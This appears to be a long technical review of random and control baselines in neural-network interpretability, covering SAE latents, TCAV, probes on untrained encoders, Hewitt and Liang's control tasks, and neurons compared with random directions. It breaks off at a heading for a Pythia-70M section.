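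Exact matches are often unavailable, so researchers set a tolerance. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared the accuracy scores of two groups of latents from the same SAEs whose firing frequencies differed by 0.7 standard deviations. Before matching, the first group scored 1.59 percentage points lower. The researchers paired latents whose frequency ranks were within 10 percentile points of each other. This reduced the frequency difference to 0.08 standard deviations, and the score gap grew to 2.07 points. With a tolerance of 5 percentile points, the gap was 2.45 points, but only 55% of the pairs remained. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so matching may not have changed the gap, but it does rule out frequency as the explanation. The latents may still have differed in other ways, such as whether they responded to grammar or to meaning.

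**Threshold and nonlinearity.** An SAE learns a suitable threshold for each latent, whereas a random direction followed by a plain ReLU has a threshold of zero, which may be a very poor choice. If the average activation projects to three standard deviations above zero along some direction, and the projections are Gaussian, the unit fires on 99.9% of tokens, and a unit with the opposite direction fires on 0.1%. Neither unit can separate tokens well, so the learned latents do better because of their thresholds. Setting each random unit's threshold to give the desired firing rate fixes this. The random units also need the same nonlinearity as the learned ones, because a ReLU can help a probe even when the directions are random, as in the film review example.

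**Number of candidates.** In the calculation for the law example, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 63% and the best of 73,728 reached 67%. The best latent in a dictionary of 73,728 would therefore score four points higher than the best of 1,000 random directions even if the latents were no better than random. If a researcher instead fixes one learned direction in advance, for instance from an earlier experiment, it should be compared with single random directions, because comparing it with the best of thousands could hide a real effect.

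**Selection on the same data.** Among 73,728 units that carry no information about law, the best-scoring one would still classify about 71 of 100 texts correctly by chance. If the researcher picks the learned latent on the texts used for the final score but picks the random unit on separate ones, only the learned latent's score is inflated in this way. Choosing both on one set of texts and scoring both on another avoids this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used three separate sets, one to train the SAE, one to assign tokens to latents and one to test the effects of removing them.

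To compare auto-interpretability scores, random and learned units need the same language models, instructions, number of excerpts, and proportion of excerpts that activate the unit. A scoring model that always answers "no" in a detection test is right 90% of the time if nine out of ten excerpts do not activate the unit, but 50% of the time if half do not. Random units tested on the first mix could therefore match learned units tested on the second even if their descriptions were unusable.

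### From random scores to a p-value

After matching, the researcher draws B random units and scores them. If k of them score at least as high as the learned unit, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1), as in a permutation test. If the learned unit is no better than a random one, all B + 1 scores come from the same distribution, so the learned unit is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the p-value the formula gives when k is 0. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using k/B instead produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a cutoff of 0.05, the researcher would then count the learned unit as better than random whenever k is 0 or 1. For a unit no better than random, this happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

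The error is worse when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with no real effect, each tested with 1,000 permutations. About 30 genes will score higher than all of their permutations and get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove.

With B = 100 random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is enough for one unit chosen in advance but not for a whole dictionary. A Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so testing 10,000 units at 0.05 requires a p-value of 0.000005 or less for each, which takes about 200,000 random draws. The same set of random directions can be used for every test if it is a fair match for all the units. Computing 200,000 projections takes little compute, but having a language model describe and score 200,000 units takes a lot, and training 200,000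 comparison networks is infeasible, so researchers who use slow tests have to choose a few hypotheses in advance.

A unit chosen as the best of m needs to be compared with the best of m random units. Suppose a researcher instead compares the best of 73,728 latents with 100 single random directions. If the latents are no better than random, the winner will still beat all 100 with 99.9% probability, and the researcher will report p = 0.01. The correct procedure draws 73,728 random units, keeps the best, and repeats this B times. For a dictionary of 10,000 latents, 19 repetitions are enough to reach p = 0.05 and use 190,000 random units in total, about as many as the Bonferroni correction needs.

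### Concept vectors from random photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used random examples to test whether an image classifier relies on a concept. To find a direction for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on photographs of striped objects from its activations on random photographs. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. For each zebra image, they calculated whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The concept's score is the share of zebra images for which it would. A score of 1 means the concept always helps, and 0.5 means it is neutral.

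The same procedure produces a vector even if the "concept" is a random set of photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random counterexamples each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. For zebras in the image classifier GoogLeNet, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in one layer, and "striped" was the most important of the remaining concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version with an explicit random baseline, in which researchers also train vectors to separate one random set from another and use a t-test to compare the average score of these vectors with that of the concept's vectors.

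A t-test on averages is far too lenient. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) applied the original test to pairs that should be unrelated, such as texture concepts for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron", and found a significant effect in every layer they tested. They attribute this to the scores of meaningless vectors, which are not normally distributed and vary more than the t-test allows for.

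The cause is easiest to see near the network's output, where the remaining computation is almost linear, so a step along a given vector changes the class score by nearly the same amount for every image. Pfau and colleagues note that any vector then gets a score close to 0 or 1. Random vectors average 0.5, but hardly any score near that. Reruns for one concept reuse the same concept images, so their scores can easily all fall on the same side of 0.5, and 500 such reruns look like overwhelming evidence.

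Their alternative shuffles the labels of the example images, trains a vector on each shuffled set, and counts how many of these vectors have a score at least as extreme as the real one. They also replaced the derivative with the actual change in the network's output after a step along the vector. With this measure held fixed, the choice of null distribution made a large difference to the shark results, before any correction for multiple tests:

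| Null distribution | Share of results wrongly called significant |
|---|---|
| t-test | 93% |
| Random directions, drawn evenly | 40% |
| Vectors trained on shuffled labels | 13% |

After a Bonferroni correction, the shuffled-label test produced no false positives. Directions drawn uniformly at random were probably too easy to beat because they don't reflect the shape of the activations, whereas a vector trained on shuffled labels partly does. These error rates assume that GoogLeNet does not use texture to recognise sharks, which is plausible but unproven. The test also uses the plain proportion k/B, so it can return a p-value of zero, though with 500 shuffles the error is small.

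More example images do not fully solve the problem. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that the vector stabilizes as the number of examples grows, but the score of a neutral concept can keep fluctuating. The score counts only whether each effect is positive or negative, so when the true effect is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign for many images at once. *α-TCAV* replaces this count with a smooth function, under which an effect near zero counts as about one half.

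### Five concepts in a volatility forecast, one survivor

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* uses random draws from the learned latents as its baseline. The researchers trained a small network to forecast the implied volatility of options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Implied volatility is the size of future price swings that an option's current price suggests. The data came from 45 trading sessions. The researchers knew in advance which market quantities might matter, so they could check the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against those quantities.

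A standard analysis looked for latents that correlated with these quantities, recurred when the SAE was retrained, and changed the forecast when the researchers altered their values (a procedure called patching). It reported five families of concepts:

- moneyness, which is how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price;
- lagged skew, an earlier measurement of how lopsided implied volatility is across those agreed prices;
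- lagged curvature, an earlier measurement of how sharply it bends;
- the current price level of the fund;
- interest rates.

The researchers then compared the effect of patching each latent with that of patching other, randomly chosen latents. The moneyness latents changed the forecast 4.49 times as much as the random ones (p < 0.001), while the average effect for each of the other four families was no larger than the baseline. The researchers also patched pairs of latents to look for interactions. The combination of moneyness and lagged skew had a larger effect than all but eight or nine of 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). This result is much weaker and would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two interactions.

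At least three of the four families that failed were present in the SAE. Probes on its latents predicted lagged skew, lagged curvature, the fund's price level and one further quantity with R² values between 0.27 and 0.49 on new data. The study concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes and the concepts the network uses are distinct populations. The baseline supports a narrower conclusion about the four failed families, because the random latents came from the same trained SAE and could include the powerful moneyness latents, which would raise the average that every other family had to beat. Skew or interest rates could fail this test even if the network made modest use of them or spread them over many latents.

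## Probes on untrained encoders and on random labels

In 2018 and 2019, researchers in natural-language processing made two of these baselines standard checks on probes. They wanted to know how much grammar an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, had learned in training. They first ran the same probes on encoders with random weights, and later also trained probes on random labels.

### Sentence encoders with random weights

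Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten probing tasks in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. In each task, a probe has to recover a simple property of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from a single vector for the whole sentence. Their best encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a list of numbers at each word. It read each sentence in both directions and built the sentence vector from the largest value that each number reached. The researchers trained copies of this encoder on several tasks, including translation, and left one copy with random weights.

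| Property (accuracy in %) | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level phrase structure | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two adjacent words have changed places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |

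Training on translation helped with phrase structure but added almost nothing for tense, and it made the words much harder to recover. Tense is easy because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95% of the test sentences, so even an average of word vectors reflects it. A probe could detect swapped words fairly often from the untrained LSTM's vectors, which is impossible from an average because it ignores word order.

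The LSTM's inputs were trained word vectors, so the comparison measures only what training the LSTM itself added. The architecture also mattered. With the same word vectors, an untrained convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through small sliding windows, reached only 47.5% on phrase structure.

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared random encoders with two trained ones on ten practical tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. InferSent, trained on human judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder. SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors, and taking the best of three random encoders on each task also slightly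 favoured the random side.

Wieting and Kiela's simplest random encoder multiplied each 300-dimensional word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pooled these over the sentence. It scored 88.8% on classifying questions by type, compared with 81.5% for a plain average of the word vectors. They conclude that a 4,096-dimensional encoder should be compared with a random baseline of the same dimension. Since linear projections add nothing for a linear classifier, much of the gain probably came from nonlinear steps such as taking the maximum over the sentence.

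Wieting and Kiela's results also cast doubt on a surprising finding by Conneau and colleagues, whose probe had to detect whether a noun or verb had been replaced with an unsuitable one. The untrained LSTM scored 73.3%, as high as the trained versions, and Conneau and colleagues suspected that the architecture had a useful bias. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7% on the same task, no better than guessing, so the earlier result may have depended on details of the setup.

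### Memorising words and their neighbours

An untrained LSTM computes each new state by multiplying the current word's vector and its own previous state by random matrices, then applying fixed nonlinear functions. Since random projections roughly preserve distances, different words still lead to different states, and traces of the preceding words remain. For example, "run" produces one state in "the run" and another in "they run". With enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise that the first state is a noun and the second a verb, even though the encoder has learned nothing about nouns or verbs.

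Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this explanation by giving the probe less data. They compared a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences with an untrained LSTM whose word vectors were also random. The probe, a small neural network, predicted either each word's part of speech (45 tags) or its CCG supertag (1,327 tags), a finer category that describes how the word combines with those around it. As a baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

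| Task and share of probe data used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| CCG supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| CCG supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| CCG supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

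When the probe is trained on all the data, training the encoder seems to improve part-of-speech tagging accuracy by three points. The improvement grows to 20 points when the probe gets only 1% of the data, or about 400 sentences. Accuracy with the trained encoder hardly fell, presumably because its states for nouns resemble one another, so the probe needs only a few examples. With the untrained LSTM, the probe has to learn many combinations of words separately, and 400 sentences contain too few of them.

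Zhang and Bowman then trained probes to predict which word stood a fixed number of positions away. The untrained LSTM did better at this than every trained encoder, as expected under the memorising explanation. The trained models' advantage in tagging therefore did not come from retaining more information about the neighbouring words.

A random encoder is less useful when the relevant words are far apart. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) studied ELMo, a language model with a word layer and two LSTM layers. They kept the trained word layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors. Across tasks such as labelling phrases and finding what a pronoun refers to, the average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 75.4 for the word layer alone and 84.4 for the full trained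 model. The learned weights accounted for over 70% of this gain, and the random layers for the rest.

Much of what ELMo had learned was still local. When Tenney and colleagues let the probe combine each word's vector with those of its immediate neighbours, it closed 72% of the gap between the word layer and full ELMo. The random encoder also combined neighbouring words, but in a form that was harder to use. As the distance between grammatically related words grew from adjacent to eight words apart, full ELMo's score fell by only seven points, while the scores of the random encoder and the local probe fell rapidly.

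### A random tag for every word

An untrained encoder shows what a probe can achieve without learned activations, but a probe on trained activations may still be memorising its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this directly in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random part-of-speech tag, drawn with the same frequencies as in the real data, so "run" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. No linguistic regularity connects the words to these tags, so a probe trained on them has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

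The tags have to stay fixed for each word. If every occurrence of "run" had its own random tag, even a probe that had memorised its training data perfectly would score at chance on new text. With fixed tags, memorised words carry over to new sentences, so test accuracy reveals how much the probe can memorise. The difference between the two test scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

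Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on ELMo's first LSTM layer, using about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags, but by 21.6 points on arbitrary ones. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on real tags, so most of that capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by randomly setting some values to zero during training, did not improve the large probe's selectivity, which was 4.1 with dropout.

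A linear probe is not always the better choice. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each vocabulary word to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links. The multilayer probe's extra accuracy could come from memorising or from structure that a bilinear probe cannot read, and we can't tell which from selectivity alone.

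### When the two controls disagree

Hewitt and Liang also ran their linear probe on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. On part-of-speech tagging, the two controls give different pictures of ELMo's second layer:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

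The second layer is 10.8 points ahead of the untrained network in selectivity but only 0.3 points ahead in accuracy, and with a multilayer probe its accuracy is 0.1 points lower. It also beats the first layer in selectivity, although the first layer has the highest accuracy. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the untrained network rely heavily on word identity, which is harder to read from ELMo's second layer. If a probe on that layer still tags equally well, it must be using other information, likely a learned representation of grammar. The argument depends on accuracy on both real and random tags. Nearly all of the 10.8-point difference comes from lower accuracy on random tags, and a layer that had simply lost information about words would also do worse on those. But such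 a layer would probably do worse on real tags too, and the second layer did not.

Zhang and Bowman's small-data results support this reading, since they also show a large difference between trained and untrained encoders that full-data accuracy had hidden. On the task of finding grammatical links, the controls give the same result. A bilinear probe scored 84.5% on the trained network's second layer and 79.9% on the untrained network, and selectivity was also higher on the second layer.

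### Information, or the effort of extracting it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, I(z; h), which is the average number of bits by which seeing the activation h reduces uncertainty about a property z. An encoder computes h from the sentence s alone, so h cannot contain more information about z than the sentence does:

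I(z; h) ≤ I(z; s)

The two sides are equal if the encoder never gives two different sentences the same activations. An untrained LSTM can meet this condition about as well as a trained one. A perfect probe would then get the same score on both, and that score would reflect the language rather than the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend studying how easily a probe can extract a property instead of how much information is present.

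They also proposed a control that changes the activations instead of the labels. A control function c replaces h with something simpler, such as a vector that depends only on the word and ignores its context. The quantity of interest is the gain

G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

Google's language model BERT, tested in eleven languages, gained at most 12% over such word-only vectors. For parts of speech, it beat them in fewer than half of the languages. A list of words and their usual tags therefore provides much of what a probe finds in BERT about parts of speech.

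These quantities are hard to estimate because real probes are imperfect. A probe's average loss on new data (its cross-entropy) is the sum of the uncertainty that h leaves about z and the probe's error, and the loss alone does not show how large each part is. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, therefore recommend choosing probes by comparison with a control and not by their loss alone. They found, in theory and in experiments, that random labels and control functions are equivalent for this purpose as long as the control is random. The two proposals therefore disagree less than they first appeared to, although the choice between measuring information and measuring ease of extraction remains.

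Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how few bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels when both sender and receiver have the activations. In online coding, the sender transmits the first batch of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next one, retraining on everything sent so far before each new batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make the message short. Another version, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds the probe's loss to a penalty for its complexity.

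Suppose a message must encode 100,000 part-of-speech labels, with 45 possible tags. The first 1,000 labels take 5.5 bits each, because no probe exists yet. With a trained encoder, the probe might give the correct tag a probability of 0.9 for all the remaining labels, and the whole message would take about 20,500 bits. With an untrained encoder, the probe might give the correct tag a probability of only 0.25 for the next 9,000 labels and reach 0.9 for the last 90,000. The two probes end up equally good, but the message takes about 37,200 bits with the untrained encoder. Description length combines the final quality of a probe with the amount of data needed to reach it. Zhang and Bowman took both into account in a similar way by comparing three sizes of training set. Voita and Titov found description length more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's settings.

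### Control accuracy depends on the network too

A control task is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by running the same control task on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They used a linear probe, a multilayer probe, and a method without a separate classifier. This third method feeds GPT-2 up to 200 learned vectors that act as an instruction, followed by the sentence and the word in question, and GPT-2 itself predicts a symbol for the tag.

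| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

On the trained network, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, which would make it the most prone to memorising. But on the untrained network it barely beats always choosing the most common tag, so by that control it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by pointing out that every method is less accurate on random tags when GPT-2 is untrained, so that accuracy can't depend only on the probe.

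Prompting is unusual because its learned vectors influence the computation in every layer and may need a trained network to have any useful effect. Its failure on the untrained GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that it cannot learn a task by itself. But the linear probe is an ordinary external classifier, and its control accuracy also fell by 13 points. Hewitt and Liang's own scores on random tags varied by 10 points between the untrained LSTM and ELMo's second layer. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when the probes being compared use the same activations. A difference in selectivity between networks or layers may only mean that words are easier to identify in one than in the other.

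Control scores affect some conclusions more than others. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity through the training of two Pythia models and finds that control scores change very little compared with real ones. For most of the properties tested, the selectivity curve has almost the same shape as the real-score curve, shifted up or down, so the control hardly affects conclusions about when a property becomes readable. For two properties of grammatical trees, selectivity is negative at every checkpoint but still rises steadily.

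The untrained baseline also varies between studies. A multilayer probe tagged parts of speech with 94% accuracy on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM and 48% on Li and colleagues' untrained GPT-2. The two studies used different architectures, datasets and probe training.

### Random labels in current practice

Barez and colleagues list control tasks among the standard checks on probes, but they define them only as random labels assigned to inputs, which also covers a much weaker test. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples in a three-class task, and probes trained on the shuffled labels reach an average accuracy of 33.2%, almost exactly chance. Probes trained on the real labels reach between 69% and 91%. This comparison can expose errors such as test answers leaking into the training data, but it cannot show how much a probe memorises, because shuffled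 labels, unlike Hewitt and Liang's fixed tags, give the probe no consistent mapping to learn and apply to test examples.

A control can change a conclusion if it lets the control probe use the same shortcut as the real one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probes function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. On a task about the colours of objects, multilayer probes put the correct answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. The data contained only about eight colours, so a probe could do this by listing them all. In every model, the control probes did at least as well as the real ones (88% against 82% in one version of Llama), so the study rejected all six results.

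Belinkov notes that Hewitt and Liang's design suits properties of words and is harder to apply to anything else. Researchers who study other properties first have to work out what a probe could memorise. In a chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, one obvious thing a probe could memorise is position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built two controls based on position.

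They took one hidden state at a time from a chain of thought and copied it into a second run of the same model that had to answer the question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B were recovering. For each of 25 reasoning tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state and tested it on different questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering state higher than a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 for guessing).

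States early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above 0.5 just by detecting a state's position. The origin control gives each position one random label, the same for every question. It is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as recovering there.

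| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control rules out that the probes do well only by memorising an arbitrary label for each position. The within-position control rules out a simpler shortcut, where the probe estimates a state's position and predicts the usual success rate there. Selectivity against this second control was positive for all 50 probes, so they distinguish recovering states from failed ones even at the same position. The weakest was Qwen's probe on a causal judgement task, with an AUROC of 0.52. Its selectivity was 0.04 against the within-position control and −0.02 against the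 origin control, so it detected little or no signal.

Neither control rules out shortcuts that involve the question or the text. Shuffling labels within a position also breaks any link between labels and question difficulty, so a probe that detects easy questions would pass. So would a probe that detects which word the model has just written, if some words tend to appear once the answer is nearly complete. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a control that could help, a classifier that sees only short sequences of characters from the text and none of the model's activations. Researchers could also run the same chains through a copy of Llama with random weights and train probes on its states to predict the original labels. The AUROC of these probes would measure how well the words and their order predict the labels without anything that Llama learned.

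## Single neurons against random directions

A neuron's direction is one of infinitely many in a layer's activation space. Researchers who interpret a network neuron by neuron assume that each neuron's direction matches a concept more clearly than a random direction would. Comparisons with random directions have supported this assumption in some layers and contradicted it in others.

### Two tests on image classifiers

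In an early comparison, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that random directions could look as interpretable as single neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they studied a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. For single neurons, they looked for a feature shared by the images with the highest activation. One neuron's top images were digits with a round stroke at the bottom. They did the same for random directions and found groups that looked just as coherent, such as digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and not in individual neurons. They judged the images by eye and did not count how many neurons or directions had a clear pattern.

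Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, came to the opposite conclusion with an automated count. They used a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, and studied a layer with 256 neurons, each of which produces a map of values across an image. They treated a neuron as firing at the 0.5% of locations where its value was highest. Their images came with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, so they could compare where a neuron fired with where each concept appeared:

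score = locations in both regions / locations in either region

A neuron with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 values and repeated the count. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) stress that a rotated layer remains just as useful for telling images apart. A linear probe on the whole layer would therefore not have revealed the difference.

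The two studies disagree mainly because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that lie furthest along a direction, whereas Bau and colleagues included every location where a neuron fired. Networks tend to place similar images close together, so the images furthest along any direction, even a random one, often come from a single cluster and look alike.

If a concept covers 0.5% of all locations, a neuron passes Bau and colleagues' test when about 8% of the locations where it fires show the concept, compared with 0.5% by chance. This threshold is low, but a direction that matches the concept only in its ten strongest images will still fail. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) treats firing on a coherent set of inputs and reliably detecting a concept as separate criteria for a unit with a single meaning. A unit can meet either one without the other.

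The rotation test may exaggerate the advantage of neurons in two ways:

- **It recognises only labelled concepts.** A person can notice any shared property, such as a curved stroke, but a rotated unit that responds to a pattern outside the 1,197 labels counts as uninterpretable. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable neurons in this layer, so the labels are reasonably good for neurons. But this doesn't tell us how many unlabelled patterns the rotated units responded to.
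- **It counts each concept once.** If fifty rotated units all matched "sky" best, they would add only one to the total. The range of detectable concepts clearly shrank, but the number of interpretable units may have fallen by less than 80%.

Even so, an 80% drop is large, and it is better evidence than a few rows of images. It shows that neurons do better than random directions on this measure, but not that they are the best directions available. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. These are also a rotation of the neurons, but one fitted to the data. The paper found that the principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations.

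### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinate axes. A layer's neurons form one basis, and any rotation of them forms another. Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. The usual cause is an elementwise nonlinearity, a function such as ReLU that acts on each neuron's value separately.

ReLU turns the activation (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same activation has coordinates of about 1.41 and 2.83. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) again. Because the result depends on the axes, training may favour some axes over others. For example, ReLU can switch off one feature without affecting another if each has its own neuron, but not if both are spread over the same neurons.

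Current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers read this total by multiplying it by a matrix W. Suppose we rotate every vector h in the residual stream with a rotation matrix Q, and replace each W with WQᵀ. The rotation then cancels out:

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

If we also rotate everything that layers write to the residual stream, the network computes the same output as before, apart from small effects of the steps that rescale activations. The architecture therefore does little to align features with single entries of the residual stream, so researchers expected these entries to be no easier to interpret than random directions. Training could still align features with single entries, because Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately, so the result depends on the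 axes.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with entries of the MLP output in Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP is a small network inside each transformer layer. A matrix and a nonlinearity produce the values of its neurons, and a second matrix mixes these values into an output for the residual stream. The researchers looked for circuits, here meaning small sets of units that let the model choose the right verb form for a subject ("the parents are") while all other units stay at their average values. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from entries of the MLP output. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results.

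Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons did better because they form a privileged basis. Each entry of the MLP's output is a weighted sum of neuron activations, so comparing the two resembles a rotation test. It differs from a true rotation test because the weights were learned and the output has fewer entries than the MLP has neurons.

### Random directions in BERT look just as meaningful

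Researchers often call entries of the residual stream "neurons" too, which affects how we should interpret a well-known result on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 entries of BERT's final hidden state for a token that represents the whole sentence. No elementwise nonlinearity produces these entries, so we would expect them to do about as well as random directions.

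The researchers took sentences from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For a given neuron or random direction, they selected the ten highest-scoring sentences from one source. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or randomly chosen.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
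|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Neurons showed no sign of an advantage over random directions, though with so few sets the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 points. Without the random directions, the only comparison would have been 80% for neurons against 14% for randomly chosen sentences, which might have suggested that most neurons encode a concept.

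The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

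Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this illusion partly to the shape of the activation space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the top sentences for any direction are likely to share a theme. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could easily tell most of them apart. A direction whose top sentences from Quora are questions about songs will therefore have top sentences from the novels that share some unrelated theme. They also list annotator error as a cause, since people can see patterns in sentences that have little in common.

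Some neurons tracked words across sources. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. About 27% of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend in the novels, and 23% did in the question-answering dataset. In 5.9% of pairs, the trend was the same in both. That is more than the roughly 3.1% expected if the two sources were unrelated, but most of the trends found in one source did not appear in the other.

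### Scoring descriptions on Pythia-70M

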